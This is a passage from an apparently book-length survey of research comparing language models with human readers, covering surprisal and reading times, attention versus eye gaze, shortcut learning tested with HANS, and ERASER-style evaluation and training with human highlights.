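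*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) reports that surprisal improves predictions of reading times in many datasets and languages. In early studies, models that were better at predicting text also fitted reading times better. From about 2022, studies of larger models with more training found the opposite. Oh and Linzen found both patterns in Pythia, a family of models whose developers released copies saved during training. As the models got better at predicting text, their fit to reading times first rose and then fell, both for self-paced reading of stories and articles (the Natural Stories corpus) and for eye tracking of newspaper editorials (the Dundee corpus). The fit peaked after about 2 billion tokens of training in models of every size.

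### Why better models fit worse

Oh and Linzen's explanation is that models now predict text much better than people do because they remember more. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, while Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a large model will probably expect "Tupelo", but many readers never knew this or have forgotten it. In one analysis of reading times, surprisal on proper names was much too low to explain how long people spent reading them, especially in larger models. Another study gave models extra training on biology and physics textbooks. A moderate amount improved their fit to readers who were experts in those subjects, but too much made it worse.

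Models also have better short-term memory than people. They can use every earlier word in the context without fading, so when a passage is repeated, they give the repeated words a probability close to one. People predict the repeated words less accurately, and their reading doesn't speed up as much as perfect recall would allow. Models also have little trouble with some sentences that confuse people. In "The old man the boat", "man" is the verb, and readers often have to start again. Surprisal predicts only mild difficulty with such sentences, possibly because a model can keep track of several analyses at once.

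If models predict human reading times poorly because they remember too much, limiting their memory should improve the fit. Several studies found that it did when models had access to only a few recent words or gave recent words more weight. But Thamma and Heilbron reported in 2025 that a human-like fleeting memory made the fit worse. Oh and Linzen call the existing evidence preliminary because most reading data come from ordinary texts, with no control over what readers knew or had to remember. They suggest timing people as they read sentences about real facts, then asking whether they knew those facts.

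Aoyama and Wilcox connect the decline to what they call a phase transition. Fairly early in training, some of a model's attention heads, the units that do the mixing within each layer, quickly become specialised. Some link grammatically related words. Others, called induction heads, copy sequences. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, these heads make B more probable.

In Pythia, the transition also comes at about 2 billion tokens, so either the transition or the amount of text could explain the peak. To separate these explanations, Aoyama and Wilcox trained small GPT-2 models with different batch sizes (the amount of text processed between adjustments), which changed when the transition happened. The peak moved with the transition in three of the four sets of reading data, but they found no such relation in the fourth, which has known errors.

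Evidence that the transition causes the decline is weaker. Aoyama and Wilcox switched off heads one at a time and found no link between a head's specialisation and its effect on the fit that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. They then trained two-layer models with a penalty for specialised attention. Penalising the grammatical patterns generally left the models with a better fit at the end of training, while penalising copying had mixed results. In many cases the fit still declined, but by less. The transition probably contributes to the decline, which is compatible with Oh and Linzen's account because copying from earlier text is a kind of short-term memory.

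### Whether surprisal explains reading

Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, object that a good fit explains little, because very different processes can produce the same surprisal. They compared GPT-2 and a Pythia model of similar size, whose final probabilities for people's sentence completions correlated at 0.92. They then checked what each model would have predicted if it had stopped at an earlier layer. Partway through a sentence about Easter Island, GPT-2's first layer already predicted common words such as "the" and "a", while an early layer of Pythia produced strings of brackets. Reading times can't show which model's process is closer to a reader's, or whether either is close.

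They also criticise the proposal to weaken models' memory until the fit improves. They think researchers should instead ask why a worse estimate of a word's probability predicts reading better.

None of this refutes the claim that unpredictable words take longer to read. Some defenders of surprisal theory consider it an advantage that the theory doesn't depend on any particular mental representation. But that makes surprisal a poor tool for testing whether a model processes text as people do.

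The doubt grew in May 2025, when the maintainers of Natural Stories, a corpus that more than 120 papers had cited, announced that the self-paced reading times in its original release were misaligned by one word. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues ask what surprisal had been measuring if it fitted the times for the wrong word so well. Part of the answer may be that in self-paced reading, a difficult word often delays the next key press as well. Earlier fits to the corpus still need to be rerun. The rise and fall also appears in the Dundee data, so it doesn't depend on this corpus alone.

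Reading times are good evidence of which words take people more effort to read, and therefore of whether a model's expectations resemble theirs. They don't show what readers took a sentence to mean, because someone can read a garden-path sentence slowly and still misunderstand it.

### Gaze and attention weights

Attention is the obvious part of a model to compare with human gaze. An attention weight sets how much of one word's vector goes into another's. In *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022) used gaze recordings of 12 native English speakers. The participants read 400 sentences from film reviews to judge their sentiment, and 407 from Wikipedia to identify relations between the people and things mentioned.

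The researchers summarised attention in two ways. One was to average the weights in the last layer. The other, attention flow, treats the weights as pipes of limited width running between layers and calculates how much can flow through them from each word. They compared both with total looking time per word, and included two simpler predictors: how rare each word is, and the E-Z Reader, an older rule-based model of eye movements. The rank correlations with looking time were:

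| Predictor of looking time | Film reviews | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, attention flow | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| BERT, average of last layer | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| E-Z Reader | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Word rarity | 0.66 | 0.41 |

On film reviews, attention flow had a correlation of 0.62 with human gaze, slightly lower than that of word frequency alone. People look longer at rare words, so a predictor can match their gaze on these reviews without detecting sentiment. On Wikipedia sentences, attention flow matched gaze clearly better than word rarity did, so it must capture something besides rarity.

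Attention flow doesn't seem to capture the reader's purpose. Training BERT on the task the readers had done left its correlations with their reading almost unchanged. Participants also read 48 Wikipedia sentences twice, once normally and once to find a relation. Attention flow correlated at 0.69 with normal reading and 0.62 with reading for the task.

The match also depends on who is reading. In *Every word counts*, Brandl and Hollenstein (2022) compared the first-layer attention of three multilingual models (mBERT, XLM-R and mT5) with the gaze of people reading in 13 languages. For native readers, the correlations with mBERT ranged from 0.27 in English to 0.57 in Greek. The correlations with XLM-R were about 0.1 higher, and those with mT5 were 0.1 to 0.2 lower.

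Averaging over all readers hides differences in how closely their gaze matches mBERT's first-layer attention. The match was weaker for people who skipped more words, with a correlation across individuals of −0.41 in their native language and −0.34 in English as a second language. Among second-language readers, it was also weaker for those with larger English vocabularies. Skilled readers skip more words, while first-layer attention is spread over most of them, so the model's attention looks most like the gaze of a slow, thorough reader.

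Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, recorded the gaze of 24 people as they read pairs of chatbot answers and chose the better one. BERT-type models matched their gaze better than GPT-type models, including Llama and Mistral. The researchers used each model's best-matching layer, which should favour models with more layers. The BERT-type models mostly had fewer, so their advantage is probably real. Newer versions of Llama matched less well than Llama 2, and the basic version of Llama 3.1 generally matched better than the one trained to follow instructions. As with reading times, more capable models didn't necessarily match people better. Word length alone correlated at 0.43 with reading time, so the word-level data again partly reflect a simple property of the text. At most three people read each answer, so individual habits may have influenced the results.

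### Why attention is weak evidence of reliance

Even if attention matched gaze perfectly, the model might not have relied on the words that people looked at. The effect of an attention weight depends on the vector it multiplies and on what later layers do with the result, so a large weight can make little difference to the output. After the early layers, the vector at a word's position also contains information from other words, as with the commas described earlier that store the sentiment of a film review. How humanlike attention looks also depends on how the weights are summarised. For the same BERT model, the correlation was 0.62 with one method and 0.14 with the other.

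Brandl and colleagues tested reliance more directly. They gave a trained BERT classifier the words of a sentence in order of importance, as ranked by each measure, and recorded how quickly the correct label became probable. The best orderings came from relevance scores for two small networks trained only on the task. For one of these networks, the scores had correlated with gaze at just 0.27 on film reviews, far below attention flow. So attention flow matched human reading more closely but was worse at finding the words that BERT needed. Like the erasure tests described earlier, this test uses incomplete text, but that was true for every measure.

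Gaze has a similar weakness as evidence about people. Someone may look at a word for a long time because it is long, rare, confusing or important to the decision, and eye tracking does not distinguish these reasons. On the Wikipedia task, the words that people looked at longest were useful to BERT, and only the two small networks gave better orderings. On film reviews, human gaze did no better than the E-Z Reader model, which does not account for the task.

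In 2019, Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*, and Wiegreffe and Pinter responded with *Attention is not not Explanation*. In 2022, Brandl and colleagues still described the question of whether attention explains a model's output as open. Attention can suggest which words a model used, but testing this requires changing the words or the model and observing the output.

### A test of the word-overlap shortcut

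Mistakes can be more revealing than attention, if researchers choose sentences on which a shortcut and a correct reading give different answers. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) did this for natural language inference, the premise-and-hypothesis task described earlier. They suspected that models were using three rules, each a narrower version of the one above it:

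| Rule: a premise implies… | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words | The lawyer was advised by the actor → The actor advised the lawyer | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors |
| any unbroken run of its words | Angry tourists helped the lawyer → Tourists helped the lawyer | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced |
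| any complete phrase or clause in it | Before the actor slept, the senator ran → The actor slept | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept |

Their test set, HANS, has 10,000 sentence pairs for each rule, and the rule fails on half of them. They tested BERT, then among the best models for this task, and three other models, all trained on the MultiNLI dataset. The models almost always answered that the hypothesis followed, so they were nearly perfect where the rules worked but mostly scored below 10 percent where the rules failed. Guessing would have scored 50 percent. When the hypothesis simply swapped the subject and object, BERT got every pair wrong.

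People did much better than the models. On a sample of the HANS sentence pairs, 95 crowd workers averaged 76 percent and three linguists averaged 97. The workers scored 75 percent when the hypothesis followed and 77 percent when it didn't. If they had relied on word overlap, they would have scored much higher when it followed, so their mistakes probably had other causes. They may still have had trouble with particular sentence types that the averages don't show. Some HANS items are close to the garden-path sentences that people are known to misread, such as one in which Jerry plays and a violin gathers dust.

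The models' failure came largely from their training data. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples, equal to about 8 percent of the original training set, most of the models did very well on HANS. BERT also improved on a different set of overlap problems, so it had learned more than the new sentence types. These results come from models from 2019 and earlier, trained on one dataset, and can't be carried over to current language models. The method is still useful because it can distinguish two strategies that score the same on ordinary test items.

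### Sentence patterns and subject areas

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models link a sentence's grammatical pattern, meaning its sequence of parts of speech, with its subject area. They trained three sizes of the open model OLMo-2 on statements connecting two names, such as a place and its country. Each type of connection had its own grammatical pattern. The wording was deliberately neutral, as in "X has a fundamental association with Y", and the model had to supply Y.

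Each model was right 92 to 94 percent of the time when given the pattern it had learned for a subject area. Accuracy fell to between 40 and 51 percent with a pattern from another area, and the largest model did no better than the smallest. Replacing words with their opposites while keeping the pattern left accuracy within the same area at 90 percent or more. Using random words in the same pattern lowered it to between 13 and 24 percent, so the pattern alone wasn't enough for the models to be right.

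The main result reflects less badly on the model than it seems to. Because the wordings were neutral, the pattern was often the best clue to whether the answer should be, for example, a country or a continent. A person who had studied the same statements might also have used the pattern, but the experiment did not test people for comparison.

Tests on existing tasks avoid this problem, because the text determines the answer. Shaib and colleagues took instructions from datasets used to train models and replaced some words with synonyms. On a sentiment task, OLMo-2-7B was right 85 percent of the time with patterns that suited the task and 48 percent with patterns from elsewhere. On an inference task, its accuracy fell from 61 to 46 percent, while Llama-4-Maverick's fell only from 84 to 81. Some models evidently depend on such patterns much more than others.

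### Regularities that no single example shows

Shaib and colleagues call a pattern τ spuriously predictive in subject area d when it is much more frequent there than in the dataset as a whole, that is, when P(τ | d) is much larger than P(τ). Both quantities are frequencies over many texts, so a reader cannot determine them from a single sentence.

The training data behind the HANS results show how hard such a regularity is to notice. Among the 392,702 examples in MultiNLI, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 that supported the word-overlap rule and 261 that contradicted it. A person who read 500 random examples would expect to see about three relevant ones. If there were exactly three, the chance that all of them supported the rule would be about 71 percent. The reader would have no reason to notice the rule. A model trained on the whole dataset is trained on all 2,419 relevant examples, and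 those supporting the rule outnumber the exceptions by more than eight to one.

Reading more examples wouldn't necessarily reveal the fault because, as with the annotation artifacts described earlier, it lies in how often different kinds of example appear. An individual example can be correct, as "The actor paid the judge" does follow from "The judge was paid by the actor". To find the fault, someone has to guess which feature to count, and there are countless candidates. Counting single words exposed the annotation artifacts but would miss word overlap, which doesn't depend on any particular word. Readers also tend to remember the gist of a sentence and forget its wording, so they are unlikely to keep count of grammatical patterns.

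People absorb regularities like this over a lifetime of reading, such as that the first noun tends to name the doer, although few could say how often they hold. But learning a regularity from thousands of sentences doesn't let a person see which one a model has learned. Someone asked to justify the label in the example about the judge might mark "paid", "actor" and "judge". A model that follows the overlap rule depends on the same words, but it would give the same label if the judge had paid the actor.

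## Using human highlights to judge machine explanations

The most common test of a machine explanation measures its overlap with human highlights. It compares only the words, although a person and a model can depend on the same words for different reasons. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) made this test a standard benchmark and collected seven datasets with human highlights, for tasks such as judging film reviews, checking claims against Wikipedia and reading reports of clinical trials. Researchers still use its measures, as *Disagreeing Rationales* did for hate speech in 2026.

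### How ERASER scores an explanation

The basic agreement score combines precision, the share of the machine's marked words that people also marked, with recall, the share of people's marked words that the machine found:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

*What Human Rationales Tell Us about Machine Explanations* (Sen, Samory and colleagues) uses the sentence "He's not too bad" to show a weakness in scores of this kind. Suppose a person marks "not", "too" and "bad" as the reason for calling the sentence positive. One machine highlight contains "not" and "bad", and another contains "too" and "bad". Both have a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, so both score 0.8. But the second leaves out "not", and anyone who saw only "too bad" would expect a negative label. ERASER's other overlap score divides the number of words shared by the human and machine highlights by the number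 that appear in at least one of them, and counts anything above 0.5 as a match. Both machine highlights score 2/3, so both count as matches.

Real highlights can leave out negations too. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows one that includes "life-affirming" from a film review but not the "not" before it. In the same study, crowd workers guessed the sentiment of reviews from machine highlights alone. When the highlights contained 10 percent of the text, the workers were right 61 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for randomly chosen words. When they saw 40 or 50 percent of the text, they did clearly better with machine highlights than with random words.

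Agreement scores don't involve the model at all. They compare two sets of words, and would come out the same if the model had ignored every one of them. ERASER therefore also scores faithfulness, using the two erasure tests described earlier. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its chosen label for the text x, and let r be the highlight:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

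sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness but, despite the name, low sufficiency, because this version of sufficiency measures a loss of confidence. Suppose a model gives "He's not too bad" a probability of 0.90 of being positive. With invented figures for the rest, the two highlights might compare like this:

| Highlight | F1 | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with it alone | Sufficiency |
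|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| too, bad | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Here sufficiency exposes the lost negation, while comprehensiveness slightly favours the worse highlight.

Many attribution methods give every word a score instead of choosing a set. For these, ERASER measures how consistently the words that people marked rank above the rest. For faithfulness, it takes the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words in turn and averages the results. DeYoung and colleagues applied three attribution methods to the same film-review classifier:

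| Method | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 |

The two columns rank the three methods in opposite orders. Someone who chose a method by its agreement with people would have picked the one whose top words mattered least to the classifier. On e-SNLI, however, which adds human highlights to the SNLI inference dataset described earlier, LIME came first on both measures. Agreement with people is therefore an unreliable guide to faithfulness.

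### Testing the human highlights

*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) found that human highlights often do poorly on faithfulness tests, which they should do well on if they are the reference. The paper tested them on six datasets with four kinds of model, from logistic regression to RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. On five of the six datasets, the highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or another simple model, even though RoBERTa was the most accurate of the four.

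Individual cases show that poor scores can have different causes. In two cases, the human highlight was incomplete. The highlight for the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997 left out the album's title, and the model's probability fell by 0.995 when it saw only the marked words. In a Wikipedia comment with two insults, the highlight covered just one, so removing it lowered the probability by only 0.001. These figures follow ERASER, where a low sufficiency score is good. Carton and colleagues reverse that score so that high is good.

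In another case the model was at fault. People marked "sits" and "laying" as the reason "A man sits on a couch" contradicts "The man is laying down on the couch". Keeping only those two words lowered the model's probability by 0.998, apparently because the model had not learned that a man who is sitting isn't lying down.

The test itself can also mislead. A polite comment contains no personal attack to mark, so its human highlight is empty. The empty highlight looked almost perfectly sufficient, with a loss of 0.029, because the model answered "no attack" even when it received no text. Carton and colleagues correct for this by comparing the loss with what the model loses on an empty text. Rearranged for ERASER's version of the score, their formula is:

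adjusted sufficiency = 1 − (loss with the highlight alone) / (loss with an empty text)

A highlight scores 1 if it preserves all of the model's confidence and 0 if it is empty. A similar correction to comprehensiveness removed most of the difference between supported and refuted claims in the fact-checking data, so the model's bias towards one answer had caused most of it.

Human highlights did better when Carton and colleagues measured accuracy instead of confidence. On four of the six datasets, RoBERTa was more accurate on the highlights alone than on the full text, though in some cases only after training on highlights. People often mark good evidence for the right label, as researchers had asked them to do, but they weren't asked to mark what a model would rely on.

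### Asking people about the model

Prasad, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align with actual model behavior?*, used explanations from people who had written hypotheses for the inference task to try to fool a model. Whenever a hypothesis fooled the model, its writer explained why the correct label was right and why the model might have gone wrong.

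The researchers turned the written explanations into scores for individual words. In the most careful version, three of them read 60 explanations and marked the words that each writer seemed to think important. The researchers then used an attribution method called integrated gradients to measure how sensitive eight models were to each word. They correlated the two sets of scores and subtracted the correlation they got using an explanation of a different example. A result of zero means that the right explanation correlated no better with the model's scores than an unrelated one did.

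The smaller version of BERT had the highest agreement score, 0.39. The smaller versions of three models averaged 0.34, and their larger versions averaged 0.23. A simple model that ignored word order scored only 0.04, so small size alone did not ensure high agreement. Excluding that model, agreement was not reliably related to accuracy on these 60 items.

Agreement was also unrelated to accuracy on HANS, which tests whether models use word overlap as a shortcut. Prasad and colleagues had hoped that models closer to human expectations would avoid such shortcuts. But the overlap rule depends on many of the same words that people highlight, so a measure of which words matter could easily miss it.

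The scores come only from items that the models got wrong, where a mismatch with human reasons is most likely. The human explanations also mix the reason for the right label with a guess about why the model got it wrong. A model could therefore lose points for ignoring words that the annotator correctly said it had ignored.

### Whose highlights?

Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, asked whether it matters who makes the highlights. They recruited 744 people in six groups, defined by two age ranges and three ethnic groups (Black, Latino and white). Each person labelled and highlighted about ten short texts from two sentiment datasets or a set of common-sense questions. To compare highlights, the researchers used only the texts that all six groups had labelled the same way.

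The groups still marked different words. On the sentiment data, the highlights of young Black annotators overlapped least with those of the other groups. The researchers also extracted highlights from 16 BERT-type models. On sentiment, the models' highlights matched those of older annotators better than those of younger ones in every ethnic group, except among white annotators on one dataset. Differences on the common-sense questions were small.

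With one of the two attribution methods, F1 averaged 0.29 across the models, and the gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups averaged 0.054, so the choice of group can change a typical score by almost a fifth. Chance probably explains some of that gap, since the best and worst of six groups will always differ a little and each group had only 26 to 50 people per dataset. It is a less likely explanation for the age pattern, which appeared in five of six comparisons.

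Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues also found that explanations of larger models generally matched human highlights less closely, although these models were better at the tasks. The exception was the common-sense data with one attribution method, where the match was closer for larger models. The general pattern supports the result of Prasad and colleagues, but both studies used models of the BERT generation.

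### What newer models show

Researchers can also get highlights by asking a large language model for them. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared these prompted highlights with attribution methods and human highlights, using five models and three tasks: inference (e-SNLI), fact-checking (FEVER) and recognising medical occupations from biographies.

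GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people most. When told how many words to choose, it reached an F1 of 53 percent on inference (27 for random words), 43 on fact-checking (34) and 61 on biographies (22). On fact-checking, all three small open models' prompted highlights scored below random words. So the older finding that larger models agree less does not seem to hold for prompted highlights. The older studies measured which words affected a model's output, so this result doesn't refute them. A more capable model may be better at guessing what people would mark.

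To test faithfulness, Fayyaz and colleagues masked the highlighted words and counted how often the model changed its label. At first, the test failed on some models. Masking every word of the inference items changed none of the labels from Mistral or Llama 2, because both were so biased towards particular answers. The researchers then trained the three open models on the tasks and repeated the test. On inference, the percentages of labels that changed were:

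| Words masked | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted highlight | 16.3 | 33.0 | 22.3 |
| Best attribution method | 50.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| Human highlight | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.0 |
| Random words | 27.0 | 26.7 | 28.3 |
| All words | 68.7 | 57.3 | 81.3 |

Two of the three models named words that affected their labels less than random words did. Poor instruction-following may explain some of this, since the models sometimes listed too few words or words that weren't in the text. Masking the human highlights changed the most labels in seven of the nine combinations of model and task, and tied for the most in one other.

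This result is compatible with Carton and colleagues' findings, though it appears to contradict them. Masking resembles the comprehensiveness test, on which e-SNLI highlights had also done best in 2020. A highlight can also beat its rivals while leaving a lot out. Masking the human highlight changed 51 percent of Llama 3's labels, while masking everything changed 81 percent. The training probably helped too, because a model trained to reproduce human labels has to use words that bear on them.

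In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) judge prompted highlights more favourably. They tested four open models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 in a later version of the study, without training them on the tasks. The prompted highlights were faithful, while attribution methods tended to pick out formatting and other structural tokens. Brandl and Eberle tested faithfulness only where the model's label was correct, whereas Fayyaz and colleagues included the errors. The two studies also used different models. Either difference could explain why they disagree about which kind of highlight is more faithful.

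Brandl and Eberle measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. They prefer it to F1, which rises when people mark a larger share of the words. On short English film reviews, prompted highlights mostly reached a kappa of 0.4 to 0.6 with human ones. Agreement depended heavily on text length and task difficulty. On claims about climate change, even three personally instructed annotators reached a kappa of only 0.36 with one another. One claim was that the polar bear population has been growing, with no indication of where or since when. A model can hardly match people much better than they match each other on such a task.

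These studies cannot establish what the strongest models of late 2026 do. The open models they tested had at most 12 billion parameters, and the version of GPT-4 Turbo they used dates from April 2024.

Language models have also begun to supply the reference highlights. *Learning to Explain* (2026) compared several models with human highlights of hate speech, chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the most reliable, and used it to mark words in two datasets that had no highlights. The paper kept only the items that Claude had labelled correctly. On sentences with grammatical errors, Claude's marks reached an F1 of 0.88. This method saves a lot of work, but a score against such a reference measures agreement between two machines, and human judgment enters only through a few checks.

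### Objections to a single standard

Sen and colleagues doubt that overlap with human highlights suits every task. They argue that it may help someone decide whether to accept a spelling correction, but that it is little help to a moderator judging sexism or hate speech, because people disagree about what those are.

Hate-speech data support them. *Disagreeing Rationales* reports agreement among annotators as Krippendorff's alpha, which also runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. On English posts, alpha was 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the highlights. On Portuguese comments that two experts had marked, it was 0.75 for the labels and 0.62 for the highlights.

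Researchers usually settle such differences by majority vote, and the choice affects the scores. Suppose three people highlight "He's not too bad". One marks "not" and "bad", another "not", "too" and "bad", and the third only "bad". The majority highlight is "not" and "bad", while the union, which includes every word anyone marked, has all three. A machine highlight of all three words scores 0.8 against the majority and 1 against the union. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, the same method scored 0.716 for overlap on the Portuguese comments when its highlights came from majority votes, and 0.321 when they came from unions.

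Some of the agreement figures that make human highlights seem reliable are also inflated. DeYoung and colleagues report an F1 of 0.80 on e-SNLI between individual annotators and the majority, but each annotator was one of the three whose votes determined that majority.

Sen and colleagues point out that the instructions also differ, with some projects asking for all the words that justify a label and others only for enough words to justify it. Annotators for e-SNLI had to mark words in both sentences for a contradiction, but could mark words only in the hypothesis for a neutral pair. A machine highlight that includes part of the premise of a neutral pair therefore scores lower, even if those words affected the model. For the film reviews that Brandl and Eberle used, one group of annotators had marked individual words and another had marked connected phrases. The second group marked more words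 like "and" and "but", probably because of its guidelines.

A different objection applies to models used for discovery. A social scientist may want a model to find associations in texts that no reader has noticed. If it succeeds, its highlights should differ from human ones, so a high overlap score would be a bad sign. Sen and colleagues conclude that neither overlap nor simulatability suits this purpose. They are right about overlap, but simulatability seems more useful than they allow. If the explanation teaches the scientist a new pattern, the scientist should be able to use that pattern to predict the model's output on other texts.

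Human highlights are still a reasonable standard for some texts, such as a film review with one clear opinion, where people mark much the same words. Sen and colleagues want researchers to choose an evaluation that suits the task and the user, and to look at overlap when the model's label is wrong, a case that studies had tended to leave out.

### Do people know their own reasons?

Even careful annotators may not know why a text struck them as positive. In a 1977 review of psychological experiments, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the processes behind their judgments and often explain their judgments with whatever reason seems plausible. In one of their own studies, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but said they chose it for its quality.

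In choice blindness experiments, people choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, the experimenter secretly hands them the other photograph, and many then explain why they chose the face they had rejected. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites this research to warn that a convincing reason from a person or a model may not identify the source of the decision. The paper allows that verbal reports can still be useful data, given assumptions about how people produced them.

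Highlights are probably less vulnerable than these reports, because anyone can look at the text and check that "superb" is praise. That makes them better as justifications than as records of how someone read the text. In many datasets they can't show how the annotators read, because the annotators were given the label and only had to justify it. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues let people choose their own labels, partly because people are prone to error when explaining someone else's choice.

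Highlights also can't show influences that aren't words. Someone who takes "The dog was bitten by the man" to mean that the dog bit the man, because dogs usually do the biting, might mark "dog", "bitten" and "man". Someone who understood the sentence might mark the same words. A model that matched both highlights could be using either the sentence's grammar or the expectation that dogs bite.

### What low agreement can reveal

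Low agreement is a reason to investigate, and its cause is rarely clear from the score. It helps to know first what random words would score and how well people agree with each other. If the machine highlight does about as well as a second person, there is little to explain. If it does much worse, running the faithfulness tests on both highlights narrows down the causes:

| Machine highlight | Human highlight | Likely cause of the low agreement |
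|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | The model relies on other evidence than people do |
| Fails | Passes | The machine explanation is poor |
| Passes | Passes | The text has more than one adequate piece of evidence |
| Fails | Fails | The evidence is spread out, or the test doesn't work on this model |

The table can only suggest where to look, because passing is a matter of degree and deleting words creates odd texts. The prompted highlights from Mistral and Llama 3 on inference fit the second row. The case in the third row is probably common in long texts. Carton and colleagues removed random parts of human highlights and found a lot of redundancy in film reviews, where a critic may praise the same film repeatedly. A person and a machine could mark different compliments and both be right. But removing either compliment may barely affect the model's prediction, so comprehensiveness can make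 both highlights look worse than they are.

A result in the first row doesn't show that the model is wrong. A highlight of "Morgan Freeman" in a film review would disagree with people and pass the tests, but so would a highlight of a real pattern that readers had missed. To tell them apart, researchers have to check whether the evidence keeps predicting the right label in new texts, such as bad reviews of Freeman's films. The formatting tokens that Brandl and Eberle found are harder to interpret. The model may store information from other words in them, as with the commas described earlier.

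## Training models to rely on the words people highlight

Researchers also train models on human highlights, to make them rely more on the words that people mark. The film-review classifier that learned to use the name "Morgan Freeman" shows why this might work. In its training reviews, the name and words such as "superb" both predicted a positive label, so the classifier could not learn from the labels alone which to rely on. A person can add that information by marking "superb" and leaving the name unmarked. A model trained on such highlights might stop using the spurious correlation and do better on new kinds of text. Several studies reported such gains. In 2022, for example, Stacey and colleagues improved natural language inference on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

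Many of these studies used attention regularisation. Regularisation is any addition to training that keeps a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Attention is convenient to regularise because training can adjust it directly, but it is weak evidence of what a model relies on.

### How highlights become a training signal

*BERT, are you paying attention?* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with the sentence "I hate this movie", in which a person has marked "hate" as the reason for a negative label. The highlight starts as 0, 1, 0, 0, with a 1 for the marked word. Attention weights add up to 1, so highlights have to as well. The softmax function ensures this by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each number and dividing each result by their total. "Hate" gets 2.718 / 5.718, or 0.475, and the other words get 0.175 each.

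BERT adds a special token at the start of every text and uses that token's final vector to choose the label. The researchers take the attention from this token to each word in the last layer, averaged over the attention heads, and compare it with the target. With invented attention weights, the comparison might look like this:

| | I | hate | this | movie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.175 | 0.475 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
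| Model's attention | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Squared difference | 0.006 | 0.076 | 0.001 | 0.106 |

The average of the squared differences, 0.047, is the regularisation loss Lr. The classification loss Lc is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label. If that probability is 0.70, Lc is 0.357. Training minimises a combination of the two:

L = Lc + λLr

The constant λ sets how much the highlights matter. With λ = 1, the total is 0.40 and nearly all of it comes from the label. With λ = 10, the total is 0.83 and more than half comes from attention. The model can lower the total by giving the correct label a higher probability or by moving attention from "movie" to "hate". After training, the model can label new text without highlights.

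Long texts make the signal very weak. The film reviews in the study averaged 489 tokens, of which people had marked 33. Softmax gives the marked tokens a combined share of about 16 percent of the attention, against 7 percent if the model spread it evenly. With an untrained BERT, the average squared difference on these reviews was below one millionth. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore scaled Lr up to the size of Lc before searching for the best λ. They also tried four other ways of measuring the gap, and none was consistently best.

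### Random words as a control

If highlights help because they mark the words people consider evidence, highlighting the wrong words should not help. Herrewijnen and colleagues tested this by picking the same number of words at random from each training text, avoiding the ones people had marked where possible. They trained BERT and DeBERTa, a later model of the same type, to focus on these random words. For comparison, they trained models without regularisation and models made to spread their attention evenly.

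The tasks were sentiment analysis, hate-speech detection and stance detection, which means deciding whether a text is for or against something. The researchers trained each model on 100, 200 or about 500 examples and on the full training set, and tested it on texts from the same source and from other sources. For BERT on film reviews from the same source, averaging their results over the five ways of measuring the gap gives these F1 scores for the labels:

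| Training reviews | No regularisation | Human highlights | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 200 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 1,472 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

With 200 or 500 training reviews, regularisation helped a lot, but using random words gave nearly all of the benefit. With the full training set, there was little room for improvement. The test set had only 189 reviews, so a difference of 0.02 is about four reviews. Each score also averages only three training runs, and the unregularised runs on 500 reviews varied widely, so part of the benefit may have come from fewer failed runs.

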